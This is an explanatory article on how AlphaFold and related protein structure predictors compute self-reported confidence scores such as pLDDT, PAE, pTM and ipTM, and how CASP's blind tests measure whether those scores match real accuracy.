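# Blind evaluation of self-reported confidence in protein structure models

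## What is a protein structure model, and how can its accuracy be checked blind?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are twenty common kinds of amino acid. Each unit in the chain is called a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. A backbone runs the length of the chain, and a side chain sticks out from it at almost every residue. Long chains often fold into several compact parts, called domains, with flexible links between them. Many proteins work as complexes of two or more chains, and the surface where two chains touch is called an interface. What a protein can bind, and so what it does in a cell, depends on its shape. Laboratories can read a sequence quickly, but determining a shape by experiment takes far more effort.

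A protein structure model is a prediction of a protein's shape, computed from its sequence and stored as a list of atom positions. The best-known source of such models is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its second version, AlphaFold2, was entered in 2020 in CASP, a blind test the field holds every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, credit AlphaFold2 with largely solving structure prediction for single chains, often with accuracy comparable to experiment. AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score, which estimates the model's accuracy at that point. This score can be wrong even where the predicted shape is right.

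### How experiments produce a reference structure

Researchers check a model by comparing it with a reference structure, which is a structure of the same protein obtained by experiment. Nearly all reference structures come from three methods. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and pass X-rays through it. A detector records how bright the scattered rays are but not their phases (how the waves line up with one another), and without the phases researchers can't compute where the electrons, and hence the atoms, lie. Crystallographers usually solve this problem by molecular replacement, in which they take a structure that resembles the unknown one, compute how it fits in the crystal, and use its phases. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many copies, combine the pictures into a three-dimensional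 map, and fit the atoms into it. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution. Radio signals from the atomic nuclei show which atoms lie close together, and researchers compute a set of structures that agree with those measurements. Of the 101 targets in the 2024 round, CASP16, 48 came from crystallography, 49 from cryo-EM and two from NMR; the remaining two had no atomic coordinates.

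Reference structures also contain errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that, for most single chains, the best models already agree with experiment about as well as experimental uncertainty allows. In CASP16, an assessor compared how well models and experimental structures fitted the cryo-EM maps, and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. So a small difference between model and reference does not by itself show which is wrong, though a large one usually does.

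### Why a user needs to know which parts to trust

Most models are more accurate in some regions than in others. A core of tightly packed residues may be nearly perfect while a loop or a tail is little better than a guess, and a single score for the whole model would hide that difference.

In one crystallography case, removing the low-confidence parts of a model determined whether a search program accepted its correct placement in the crystal. Oeffner, Croll and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE*, used AlphaFold's model of human exonuclease 5 for this kind of search, called molecular replacement. The enzyme's crystal structure came out only after AlphaFold's training. AlphaFold had given low confidence to several stretches of the model, including residues 31 to 70 and 357 to 373. With these stretches left in, the program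 found the correct placement but rejected it because they overlapped neighbouring copies of the protein, and two copies cannot occupy the same space. After a second program removed the stretches, the search found the correct placement easily, and the score for agreement with the X-ray data was 676, compared with 582 for the placement rejected earlier.

That second program removes, by default, every residue with a confidence below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Oeffner and colleagues translate this cutoff into an expected error of about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). *Slice’N’Dice* describes another tool for the same job with the same default, 70 on a scale of 100. A fixed cutoff depends on the confidence values themselves, not just their order. If a system ranked its residues correctly but scored them all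 20 points too high, the program would keep inaccurate stretches. Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, make the same point about users in general, who read the actual values and not just the order within a model.

### The blind test

A developer who already knows a protein's structure can tune a method until its model matches, often without meaning to. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, prevents this by testing methods on structures that are not yet public. Experimental groups tell the organisers about structures they expect to publish soon, and the organisers release the sequence of each target protein or complex. Predictors submit their models and their confidence in them by a deadline, and nobody compares either with the reference structure until the deadline has passed.

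According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, fully automatic servers in the 2026 round, CASP17, usually had 72 hours for a target, and groups with human experts usually had two weeks. A team could submit up to five models per target, and the organisers asked for per-residue accuracy estimates on all targets. Independent assessors score the models from anonymised results and may not compete as predictors in the parts they judge (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*). The 2024 round, CASP16, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. It is the latest round with results, because the 2026 prediction season has closed but CASP will publish the assessment only on the eve of its conference on 30 November.

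The procedure hides the target's own structure, but the structures of related proteins may already be in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive from which AlphaFold's training data came. An "unseen" target can therefore be anything from a close relative of a known protein to a protein with no known relative. The targets are whatever experimental groups happen to be solving and are willing to share, so they are not a random sample of proteins. For CASP17, the organisers asked in particular for kinds that are hard for current systems, such as complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind.

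### Self-estimates and third-party estimates

CASP collects two kinds of accuracy estimate. A self-estimate is a predictor's stated confidence in its own model. A third-party estimate comes from a separate method that judges the accuracy of a finished model made by someone else. Third-party estimates belong to the category now called estimation of model accuracy (EMA), formerly model quality assessment.

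Fadini and colleagues point out that a predictor's self-estimate can draw on full information about how the model was built, whereas an outside method works independently of that process. The outside method may have a different advantage, since in CASP it can compare many groups' models of the same target and find where they agree. Users also need an outside method when they compare models from several systems, whose self-estimates may not be comparable. In CASP17, outside methods rate the interfaces of complexes and no longer rate single proteins. They have two days to assess models from the participants and from MassiveFold, a tool that generates thousands of AlphaFold2 models per target.

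AlphaFold writes its confidence estimates into the column of the coordinate file that crystallographers had long used for the B factor, a measure of how spread out an atom's position is. The two scales run in opposite directions, because a high B factor means the atom's position is uncertain. Oeffner and colleagues warn that software which reads the column without converting the values will give the most trustworthy residues the least weight.

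### Measuring accuracy: the lDDT

Estimating a model's accuracy requires a definition of accuracy. For several years, CASP asked predictors to estimate the error in atomic positions, in ångströms. Measuring this error requires superimposing the model on the reference structure, and different superpositions give different errors. AlphaFold2 instead predicts the local distance difference test (lDDT), a score that does not require superimposing the structures. CASP adopted the predicted score, pLDDT, as its standard for self-estimates starting with CASP15 in 2022.

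Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, define the score by comparing distances inside the model with the same distances inside the reference structure:

1. In the reference structure, list every pair of atoms that belong to different residues and lie less than 15 Å apart, and note each distance.
2. Measure the same distances in the model. If the model lacks one of the two atoms, the distance counts as not preserved.
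3. For each of four tolerances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å), work out what fraction of the listed distances the model reproduces to within that tolerance.
4. Average the four fractions.

The score ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 if multiplied by 100. A single residue's score uses only the distances that involve that residue's atoms. A simpler variant uses only one atom per residue, the central backbone carbon (Cα), and ignores the side chains.

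Suppose that a residue has 40 distances on its list. The model reproduces 10 of them to within 0.5 Å, 20 to within 1 Å, 30 to within 2 Å and 36 to within 4 Å. Each count includes the ones before it, because a distance that passes a strict tolerance also passes the looser ones. The fractions are 10/40, 20/40, 30/40 and 36/40, so

lDDT = (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.60.

The same score can be calculated by giving each distance partial credit. The 10 most accurate distances earn a full point each, the next 10 earn three quarters of a point, the 10 after that earn half a point, and the next 6 earn a quarter. The last 4 earn nothing. The total is 24 points out of 40, which is again 0.60. Errors of 5 Å and 50 Å both earn no points, so a few badly misplaced atoms cannot dominate the score, as they can when one averages squared position errors.

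Even models with the wrong fold score well above zero on lDDT, so a score of 0.60 means less than it might seem. Mariani and colleagues built 200 such models and found a median lDDT of 0.20, because wrong models still contain helices and strands, whose short internal distances are correct. Scores for wrong models also vary with the type of protein. When the team kept the right fold but slid the sequence along it, scores settled near 0.28 for one helix-rich architecture and near 0.22 for a barrel of strands. For one long, thin CASP target, models with lDDT scores of 0.4 to 0.6 scored only 0.2 to 0.35 on a stricter overall measure. It is therefore safer to use lDDT to compare models of the same protein than models of different proteins. Few models reach 1, because side chains on the surface vary. The full version of the test also gives no credit for impossible chemistry, such as bonds that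 are far too short or atoms that overlap, which lowered one model's score from 0.682 to 0.571.

The lDDT needs no superposition, the step of laying one structure on the other, because the distance between two atoms in a model stays the same however one turns or shifts the model. This helps when a model of a two-domain protein has each domain correct but the hinge between them at the wrong angle. A superposition will usually match the larger domain, so every residue of the smaller one appears to be in the wrong place. The lDDT penalizes only the distances that cross the boundary between the domains. On models of multi-domain targets from the 2010 round, whole-structure lDDT followed the scores of the separate domains closely (R² = 0.89), while a score based on superposition followed them much less closely (R² = 0.58). The 15 Å limit came from the same data. With a much shorter limit, lDDT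 measures little more than which atoms touch, and with a longer one, the position of the domains begins to affect the score.

Comparing distances also helps when the reference structure is uncertain. For one NMR target with 20 equally valid structures, Mariani and colleagues scored each structure against the others. A superposition score changed by almost 12 points depending on which structure served as the reference. A version of lDDT that accepts any distance within the range found across all 20 structures, plus the usual tolerance, varied by less than 1%.

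Because of this design, lDDT is a weak measure of how well large parts of a model fit together. The model of an 810-residue fly protein that Oeffner and colleagues examined was locally quite accurate, but when one end was aligned, the other was about 15 Å out of place. The standard lDDT also takes its list of distances from the reference alone, so it may not penalize a model for contact between two chains that don't touch in reality. In CASP16, Fadini and colleagues added such false contacts to the list when they judged interfaces.

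Two other scores cover these gaps. The TM-score measures how similar two whole structures are after superposition, adjusted for length. According to *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024), a score of 1.0 is a perfect match, scores above 0.5 indicate the same fold, and scores below 0.17 are typical of unrelated proteins. DockQ rates an interface from 0 to 1 by combining the share of true contacts that the model recovers with two measures of how far the chains are from their correct positions.

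An accuracy score lets us check a system's self-estimate. The residue in the worked example scored 0.60, so a stated confidence of 0.60 would have been exactly right. A confidence of 0.90 would have overstated the accuracy by 0.30, and a user who discards residues with confidence below 0.7 would have wrongly kept this one. A single residue is not enough to judge the system, so a blind evaluation tests whether stated confidence matches measured accuracy over many residues and many targets, using structures the system has not seen.

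## How does AlphaFold work out its own confidence?

AlphaFold2 computes its confidence scores in the same run that produces the structure model. A neural network turns the protein's sequence into atom positions, and small extra networks use some of its intermediate values to estimate the error. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and the developers' first tests of it. During training, the network predicted structures that experimenters had already solved, so the training program could compare both the model and its confidence scores with the solved structure. A new protein has no solved structure to compare with, so its confidence scores are a forecast based on the errors the network made on the training proteins.

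### Where the scores come from in the network

AlphaFold2 starts from the protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the structures of a few related proteins. The alignment helps because residues that touch tend to change together as proteins evolve. The first and largest part of the network, the Evoformer, turns these inputs into two arrays of numbers. One has an entry for each residue in each aligned sequence. The other, called the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues. *Protein complex prediction with AlphaFold-Multimer* (2021), which covers the version trained for complexes, describes the pair representation as information about the relative positions of amino acids.

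The next part, the structure module, places the residues in space. It starts with all of them at the same point and in the same orientation, then moves and turns each one as a rigid piece until they form a protein. As it does this, it updates the single representation, which is a list of numbers for each residue. AlphaFold2 computes pLDDT from the final single representation, so pLDDT has one value per residue. It computes its estimates of relative position from the final pair representation, and these have a value for every pair of residues.

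### pLDDT: an average over 50 possible scores

The quantity that AlphaFold2 predicts is lDDT-Cα, the one-atom-per-residue variant of lDDT. The developers divided its scale, from 0 to 100, into 50 bins. Each bin is two points wide, so the centres lie at 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99. For each residue, a small network reads the single representation and gives every bin a probability, and the 50 probabilities add up to 1. The pLDDT is the expected value, which means each bin centre multiplied by its probability, all added together:

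pLDDT = p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 3 + p₃ × 5 + … + p₅₀ × 99.

Suppose that the network gives a residue a probability of 0.7 for the bin centred at 91, 0.2 for the bin at 71 and 0.1 for the bin at 31. Then

pLDDT = 0.7 × 91 + 0.2 × 71 + 0.1 × 31 = 63.7 + 14.2 + 3.1 = 81.0.

The coordinate file records only the 81.0. It would record the same number for a residue where the network put all its probability on the bin centred at 81. By the network's own estimates, the residue in the example has a one-in-ten chance of being badly wrong and the other has none. Both residues pass the default cutoff of 70 that crystallographers' software uses to trim models.

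To train this part of the network, the training program calculates the true lDDT-Cα of each residue in the model the network has just produced and finds the bin that score falls in. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that bin. For the residue above, the loss is 0.36 if the true score falls in the bin at 91, 1.61 for the bin at 71 and 2.30 for the bin at 31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

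This loss, called cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that among many residues of the same kind, 70% belong in the bin at 91, 20% in the bin at 71 and 10% in the bin at 31. A network that assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.80. One that assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.97, because the extra loss on residues in the two lower bins outweighs the reduction on those in the top bin. This is a good reason to expect some calibration on the proteins used in training. But networks usually do better on those than on new examples, so the error rates learned in training could be too low for a new protein, and the confidence too high. Checking for this requires tests on new proteins.

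The developers of AlphaFold2 also applied the confidence loss only to experimental structures with a resolution between 0.1 and 3 Å. Resolution measures how fine a detail the experimental data can show, and smaller values are better. In a less detailed structure, some atoms may be in the wrong place. A correct model would then score a low lDDT, and the network would learn to assign low confidence to correct models. The drawback of the filter is that the network learns about its errors only from proteins that gave sharp experimental data.

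Because lDDT-Cα leaves out side chains, pLDDT in AlphaFold2 measures confidence in the backbone. Jumper and colleagues note that lDDT-Cα also does not penalize clashing atoms or impossible bonds. However, across 5,317 protein chains, they found that side chains more often point the right way where the backbone is accurate, so a high pLDDT is also indirect evidence that side chains are oriented correctly.

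A low pLDDT has two possible explanations, which the score alone doesn't distinguish. The protein may have a definite shape that the network failed to find, or the region may have no fixed shape. Google DeepMind (2021) reports evidence that some regions with low pLDDT are unstructured when the protein is on its own, and that the score can change sharply along a chain, from high in a folded domain to low in the linker next to it.

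AlphaFold2 also uses confidence to choose among its own predicted structures. The developers trained five versions of the network from different random starting points, and only some versions use structures of related proteins. The system runs all five and selects the prediction with the highest confidence. An error in the confidence score can therefore change which structure a user receives, as well as how much the user trusts it.

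### PAE: how far off one residue is, seen from another

Like the lDDT it predicts, pLDDT is a weak guide to how the parts of a model fit together. One target from the 2020 round, H1065, is a complex of two different chains. When researchers ran AlphaFold2 on it, all five models had nearly the same pLDDT, but only one agreed well with the experimental structure. The predicted aligned error (PAE) between the two chains was clearly lower for that model than for the others.

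The University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* defines PAE as the expected position error at one residue when the predicted and true structures are aligned on another. With a reference structure in hand, one could measure this error directly for any two residues, i and j:

1. Lay residue i of the model exactly on residue i of the reference structure, so that both its position and the orientation of its backbone match.
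2. Move the rest of the model along with it as one rigid body.
3. Measure the distance between residue j in the model and residue j in the reference structure. Call this distance eᵢⱼ.

A new protein has no reference structure, so AlphaFold2 estimates the aligned error from the pair representation. As with pLDDT, it assigns probabilities to bins and calculates the expected value. There are 64 bins, each half an ångström wide except the last, which covers every error above about 31.5 Å. The PAE therefore can't rise above about 32 Å, and it can't distinguish a chain that is 40 Å out of place from one that is 100 Å out of place.

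The error depends on which of the two residues is used for the alignment. Suppose residue i sits in a loop, in nearly the right position but tilted by 10 degrees. Aligning on i rotates the whole model by 10 degrees, and a residue 60 Å away ends up more than 10 Å from its true position. If the distant residue has the right orientation, aligning on it instead puts i almost where it should be. Programs therefore display PAE as a square grid in which the halves on either side of the diagonal can differ.

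For a protein with two domains, the grid usually shows two blocks of low error along the diagonal, one for each domain. The areas outside the blocks show AlphaFold's confidence in the domains' relative positions. Google DeepMind gives examples of two proteins whose individual domains are predicted with high confidence, but the relative positions of the domains are predicted with high confidence in only one of them.

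The version of AlphaFold2 entered in the 2020 blind test did not have this output. Jumper and colleagues added it afterwards by training the five networks a little further with an extra loss for predicting the TM-score.

### pTM and ipTM: one number for the whole

A grid of errors for a protein of 400 residues has 160,000 entries, which is too many for ranking models. AlphaFold2 can condense the same predictions into one number, an estimate of the TM-score. To compute a true TM-score, one lays the model on the reference structure, measures the distance dⱼ by which each of the N residues misses its true position, and averages a score for each residue:

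TM-score = the highest value, over all superpositions, of (1/N) Σⱼ 1 / (1 + (dⱼ/d₀)²)

with d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(N − 15) − 1.8, in ångströms.

A residue in exactly the right place scores 1, one at a distance d₀ from its correct position scores one half, and one very far away scores close to 0. d₀ grows with the length of the protein, because the same error matters less in a large structure. For a protein of 200 residues, it is about 5.3 Å.

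AlphaFold2 cannot try out superpositions on a structure it does not have. It can, however, estimate what would happen if one aligned the model on any single residue i, because that is what the probabilities behind the PAE describe. So it replaces dⱼ by eᵢⱼ, takes the expected value, and keeps the residue i that gives the best result:

pTM = the highest value, over all residues i, of (1/N) Σⱼ E[ 1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²) ]

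where E stands for the expected value over the 64 bins.

The expected value depends on the full set of probabilities, so one cannot compute pTM from the PAE grid alone. If the network assigns equal probability to errors of 2 Å and 20 Å for a pair in a protein of 200 residues, the PAE is 11 Å. An error of exactly 11 Å would score 0.19. But an error of 2 Å scores 0.87 and one of 20 Å scores 0.06, so the expected score, which enters pTM, is 0.47.

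The formula also tends to give a value slightly below the true TM-score, even if all the probabilities are correct. The true TM-score uses the best of all possible superpositions, while pTM uses only those that match one residue exactly. That residue, i, also has to be chosen without knowing the actual errors.

For complexes, pTM can be high although the chains are in the wrong arrangement. Consider a complex of one chain with 300 residues and one with 100, in which AlphaFold predicts the shape of each chain with near certainty but has no idea where they touch. Aligned on a residue in the long chain, 300 of the 400 residues score close to 1 and the others close to 0, and the pTM is about 0.75. The interface version of the score, ipTM, removes this problem by counting only residues in other chains than i:

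ipTM = the highest value, over all residues i, of (1/Mᵢ) Σⱼ E[ 1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²) ], for j outside the chain of i

where Mᵢ is the number of residues outside that chain. In the example ipTM would be close to 0. Despite its name, ipTM does not look only at the residues that form the interface. The sum runs over the whole of the other chains, so a long floppy tail far from the contact also lowers it.

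UCSF ChimeraX's *AlphaFold Error Estimates*, a guide to viewing the scores in a molecular graphics program, distinguishes pLDDT, which is used to assess placement in the local environment, from PAE, which is used to assess the placement of domains relative to one another. The uses of these two scores, and of pTM and ipTM, are as follows.

| Score | One value for | What it estimates | What it can miss |
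|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | each residue (in AlphaFold3, each atom) | whether the local shape is right | domains or chains in the wrong arrangement |
| PAE | each ordered pair of residues | whether two parts are correctly placed relative to each other | the size of errors above about 32 Å |
| pTM | the whole model | whether the overall fold is right | a small chain in the wrong place |
| ipTM | the whole complex, or a pair of chains | whether the chains are correctly placed relative to each other | which part of a chain is at fault |

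### What AlphaFold3 changed

AlphaFold3 predicts complexes that may contain DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions as well as proteins. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion process. The process starts with atoms at random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains. Different starting positions can produce different models of the same complex.

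AlphaFold2 produced a complete model for every training example, so the training program could score the model and compare the score with the stated confidence. This method doesn't work for a diffusion network, which is trained on single steps. The program adds random noise to a true structure and the network has to recover the original, so there is no finished model to score. Abramson and colleagues solved this by having the system also generate a complete structure during training, in a "mini-rollout" that uses larger steps than normal to save time. The program matches identical chains and molecules in the generated structure with their counterparts in the true one, calculates the errors, and uses them to train the part of the network that estimates confidence.

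In systems of this type, the confidence part takes the generated structure as an input, as a diagram in *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) shows. It needs the structure to rank several models of the same complex, because all the models from one run of the main network share the same pair representation. The confidence part is trained on structures made with large steps but scores structures made with normal steps, which may be a weakness. If the two kinds of structure have different errors, the confidence could be inaccurate even for familiar proteins.

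AlphaFold3 gives a pLDDT for each atom instead of each residue, so it can mark a single side chain or one end of a drug molecule as uncertain. This pLDDT estimates a modified lDDT, which compares the distances from each atom to the central atoms of nearby protein residues or nucleotides. DNA and RNA are larger, so it makes sense to include distances beyond 15 Å for them, and Abramson and colleagues use 30 Å when they score nucleic acids. A pLDDT of 80 from AlphaFold3 and one of 80 from AlphaFold2 therefore estimate somewhat different quantities. AlphaFold3 also keeps PAE and adds PDE, a grid of expected errors in the distances between pairs.

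Users depend more on these scores with AlphaFold3 than they did with AlphaFold2. When AlphaFold2 cannot predict a shape for a region, it typically draws a long, loose ribbon, which an experienced user can recognise without checking the score. AlphaFold3 uses a diffusion process, which produces sharply defined local structure even when the position is uncertain and can generate compact, plausible shapes for regions that have none. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, so that AlphaFold3 would draw loose ribbons in these regions too. False shapes still occur, and although they usually have very low confidence scores, they may not look wrong.

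AlphaFold3 also relies more on confidence to choose between models. In most of the developers' tests, it produced 25 models per complex, from five runs of the network with five diffusion samples each, and kept the one ranked highest by confidence. AlphaFold Server, the web version, returns five, according to EMBL-EBI, a European institute for biological data. The ranking combines pTM and ipTM with terms that penalise overlapping atoms and reward disorder. For antibodies bound to their targets, the top-ranked model kept improving as the number of runs grew, even up to 1,000. The ranking must therefore carry information about these interfaces, because choosing a model at random would give no better results with more runs. The confidence values themselves could still be inaccurate, even if their order is useful.

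### The developers' own tests

Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold2's confidence on structures that entered the Protein Data Bank after 30 April 2018, the last release date in the training set. They removed duplicates, NMR structures, very short and very long chains, and all but one chain from each group of similar sequences. That left 10,795 chains. For each chain they compared the confidence with the measured lDDT-Cα, and a straight line fitted to the results was

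lDDT-Cα = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, with a correlation of r = 0.76.

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an average accuracy of 88.6, and chains with a pLDDT of 70 averaged 68.6. The stated confidence was therefore too high by between one and two points on average, which is negligible in practice. The correlation describes the scatter around the line. Its square, 0.58, is the share of the variation in accuracy between chains that the line accounts for. Much of the rest is error in the stated confidence of individual chains, which was too high for some and too low for others. Because the comparison is by chain, it doesn't show how well pLDDT identifies the inaccurate residues within a chain.

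The fitted line was TM-score = 0.98 × pTM + 0.07, with r = 0.85. A pTM of 0.5 corresponded to an average TM-score of 0.56, so pTM slightly underestimated the TM-score, as expected from the way pTM is calculated.

Abramson and colleagues tested the confidence scores on 8,856 complexes released between May 2022 and January 2023, after a training cutoff of 30 September 2021. They grouped the top-ranked predictions by confidence and plotted the accuracy of each group, comparing ipTM with DockQ for pairs of proteins and average pLDDT with the modified lDDT for single molecules. Accuracy rose with confidence, and they call the scores well calibrated. They give no regression line or correlation in the text, so the result is hard to compare with AlphaFold2's. In one complex they show in detail, PAE was low for two pairs of chains whose interfaces were predicted correctly (DockQ above 0.7) and highest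 for two pairs whose interfaces were entirely wrong (DockQ near 0).

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is a useful comparison because its developers trained structure prediction and confidence estimation separately. The system generates structures of single chains in a way closely related to diffusion, but without a pair representation. After training it to predict structures, the developers froze it and trained a separate confidence module, which passes a finished structure through the frozen network once more and turns the result into a pLDDT. Like AlphaFold2, it uses 50 bins and a cross-entropy loss. The correlation between pLDDT and lDDT-Cα was 0.77 on the 183 targets of CAMEO22, a public benchmark, and 1,000 random chains released after January 2023.

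This is almost the same as AlphaFold2's 0.76, but it does not show that the two are equally good, because the test proteins were different and a correlation rises when a test set contains a wider mix of easy and hard cases. SimpleFold does show that a confidence module can give useful estimates even when it is added later, to a structure predictor that no longer changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the module could also provide third-party estimates for models made by other systems, but they have not tried this.

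SimpleFold's confidence also depends partly on AlphaFold's. Wang and colleagues trained its confidence module on experimental structures and about 270,000 structures from AlphaFold's public database, selected for an average AlphaFold pLDDT above 85. For the database structures, the "true" lDDT measures agreement with AlphaFold, not with an experiment. Where AlphaFold is confident and wrong, the module learns to give high confidence to the same mistake.

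### Why a blind test is stronger evidence

All of these tests are retrospective, meaning the developers ran a finished system on structures that were already public. The cutoff dates keep the test structures themselves out of the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. The tests are also far larger than any blind round. CASP14 assessed AlphaFold2 on 87 protein domains, while the developers' own test used 10,795 chains, too many for the fitted line to be the result of a few lucky targets.

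A date cutoff doesn't remove proteins that have relatives in the training set. When Jumper and colleagues reported the accuracy of AlphaFold2's backbones, they excluded every protein with more than 40% sequence identity to a training protein, even over a small part of the chain, which left 3,144 proteins. They tested confidence on all 10,795, so about seven in ten had such a relative. Abramson and colleagues also filtered out relatives for several of their accuracy results but not for their analysis of confidence. Systems tend to be both confident and right about proteins with close relatives, so an average taken mostly over those proteins is of little use to someone with an unusual protein. It would have been easy to report the same figures for the smaller set.

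Developers can tune a model to the test structures, which CASP is designed to prevent, even if none of those structures are in the training data. Abramson and colleagues tracked AlphaFold3's accuracy on an evaluation set throughout training and chose which version to keep by a weighted average of such scores. If the same structures are also used to test the confidence, it will look somewhat more accurate than it is, and nobody outside the company can say by how much. The developers also decide which proteins to exclude, which measure to compare the confidence with, and whether to publish the outcome. AlphaFold3's developers compared its pLDDT with a measure of their own that is, in their words, "closely related" to what the confidence part was trained to predict.

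The published figures may still be right, since a slope of 0.997 over more than ten thousand chains is hard to get by selection alone. But in a blind round, the developers choose neither the targets nor the measure.

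## How does a blind test score a confidence estimate?

CASP's assessors have more than once changed how they score confidence estimates. They can compare a predictor's stated confidence with the measured accuracy in several ways, and the same estimates may look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### From ångströms to pLDDT

Predictors have been able to state the reliability of each residue since CASP2 in 1996, according to Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007) in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. They wrote it in the B-factor column, which has no other use in a predicted model, and later gave it as an expected error in ångströms. From CASP7 in 2006, third-party estimators could also assess other people's models, giving each model an overall score between 0 and 1 and each residue an error in ångströms.

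The error in a residue's position depends on how the model is superimposed on the experimental structure. CASP's assessors usually superimpose each evaluation unit separately, where a unit is one domain or several that belong together. A residue beyond a wrongly bent hinge may be 1 Å out of place when the assessor superimposes only its domain, and 30 Å when the assessor superimposes the whole chain. Both figures are correct, but the column for error estimates holds only one value per residue.

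Predictors could not be sure which units of the protein the assessors would use. Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* that this choice depends partly on whether any group found the right orientation between two parts of the protein. The right way to state an error therefore depended partly on how well the other groups did.

In CASP13, held in 2018, the website's instructions asked for error estimates in ångströms but did not mention superposition. The assessors wanted the error within a domain, and most groups that built their models from known structures supplied that. DeepMind, which entered the first AlphaFold as A7D, gave the error relative to the whole chain. Croll and colleagues call this interpretation equally valid, but it made many of A7D's estimates 10 to 100 times larger than they expected.

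CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula that turned these errors into a score, the accuracy self-estimate (ASE):

ASE = 100 × (1 − mean of |S(eᵢ/d₀) − S(dᵢ/d₀)|), with S(x) = 1 / (1 + x²) and d₀ = 5 Å

where eᵢ is the stated error of residue i and dᵢ is the measured one. The function S is the curve from the TM-score, but with d₀ fixed at 5 Å for proteins of every length. Perfect estimates earn an ASE of 100. A predictor who states 5 Å for a residue that is 1 Å out of place loses 46 of that residue's 100 points. Stating 20 Å for a residue that is 50 Å out of place loses only 5, since both numbers mean that the position is useless.

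Under this formula, the misunderstanding in CASP13 could greatly lower a score. A residue with a stated error of 30 Å and a measured error of 1 Å scores about 7 points. The same entry would have scored 100 if the assessor had superimposed the whole chain and measured an error of 30 Å.

Blank entries were another weakness. According to *Assessment of model accuracy estimations in CASP12* (Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018), the assessors replaced a missing estimate with a very large error so that it would add almost nothing to the score. This works for a correctly placed residue, but for a badly misplaced one, a very large error is close to the truth, so the formula gives a blank entry nearly full marks.

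The switch to pLDDT, which CASP announced for CASP15, largely ended the confusion over superposition. It also made the ASE simpler, because lDDT already has a fixed range:

ASE = 100 − mean of |pLDDTᵢ − lDDTᵢ|

with both values on a scale from 0 to 100. An ASE of 92 means that the stated confidence was wrong by 8 points on average. As Fadini and colleagues put it, a local measure is less dependent on how assessors define the units. Some dependence may remain at the edges, where a residue has neighbours that belong to the next unit.

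Predictors could still misread the new instructions. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) mentions a handful of groups whose confidence values were apparently not on the 0 to 100 scale. A predictor who writes 0.9 instead of 90 for a residue with an lDDT of 90 loses about 89 points, even if the same error on every residue leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged.

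### Deviation, correlation and ROC area

For CASP16, Fadini and colleagues replaced the average absolute deviation with the root-mean-square (RMS) deviation:

RMS deviation = √( mean of (pLDDTᵢ − lDDTᵢ)² )

A lower deviation is better. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so one residue that is off by 30 points counts as much as nine that are off by 10. The team calculated the deviation both per residue and per atom. If a group gave only one value per residue, the team assigned that value to every atom in the residue.

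Two other common measures depend on relative values. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely a plot of stated confidence against measured accuracy follows a straight line. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, whatever the line's slope or height. Spearman's version replaces the values with their ranks, so only the order matters.

To compute the area under the ROC curve, the assessor first divides the residues into good and bad ones. *Predicting residue‐specific qualities of individual protein models*, for example, counts a residue as good if it lies within 3.8 Å of its true position. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen good residue has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

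The table uses a small example to show how the measures can disagree. It compares four possible sets of estimates for a five-residue model with measured lDDT values of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40. For the ROC area, residues with an lDDT of at least 70 count as good.

| Estimates | Pearson's r | ROC area | ASE | RMS deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 70, 60, 40, 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 90, 88, 85, 70, 55 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 92.6 | 8.7 |
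| 73 for every residue | undefined | 0.5 | 81.6 | 20.4 |
| 80 for every residue | undefined | 0.5 | 83.0 | 21.6 |

The estimates in the first row correlate perfectly with the true values, but each is 20 points too low. A crystallographer who removes every residue with an estimate below 70 would lose the third, which is accurate. The estimates in the second row have a slightly lower correlation and a much smaller deviation. They are still too high for the two worst residues, and the cutoff would keep the fourth, whose lDDT is only 60.

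A constant estimate of 73, the average of the five true values, doesn't show which residue is bad. Yet it has a higher ASE than the first row and almost the same RMS deviation. A system can therefore have a low deviation without being able to tell its good residues from its bad ones, just as it can have a high correlation with inaccurate estimates.

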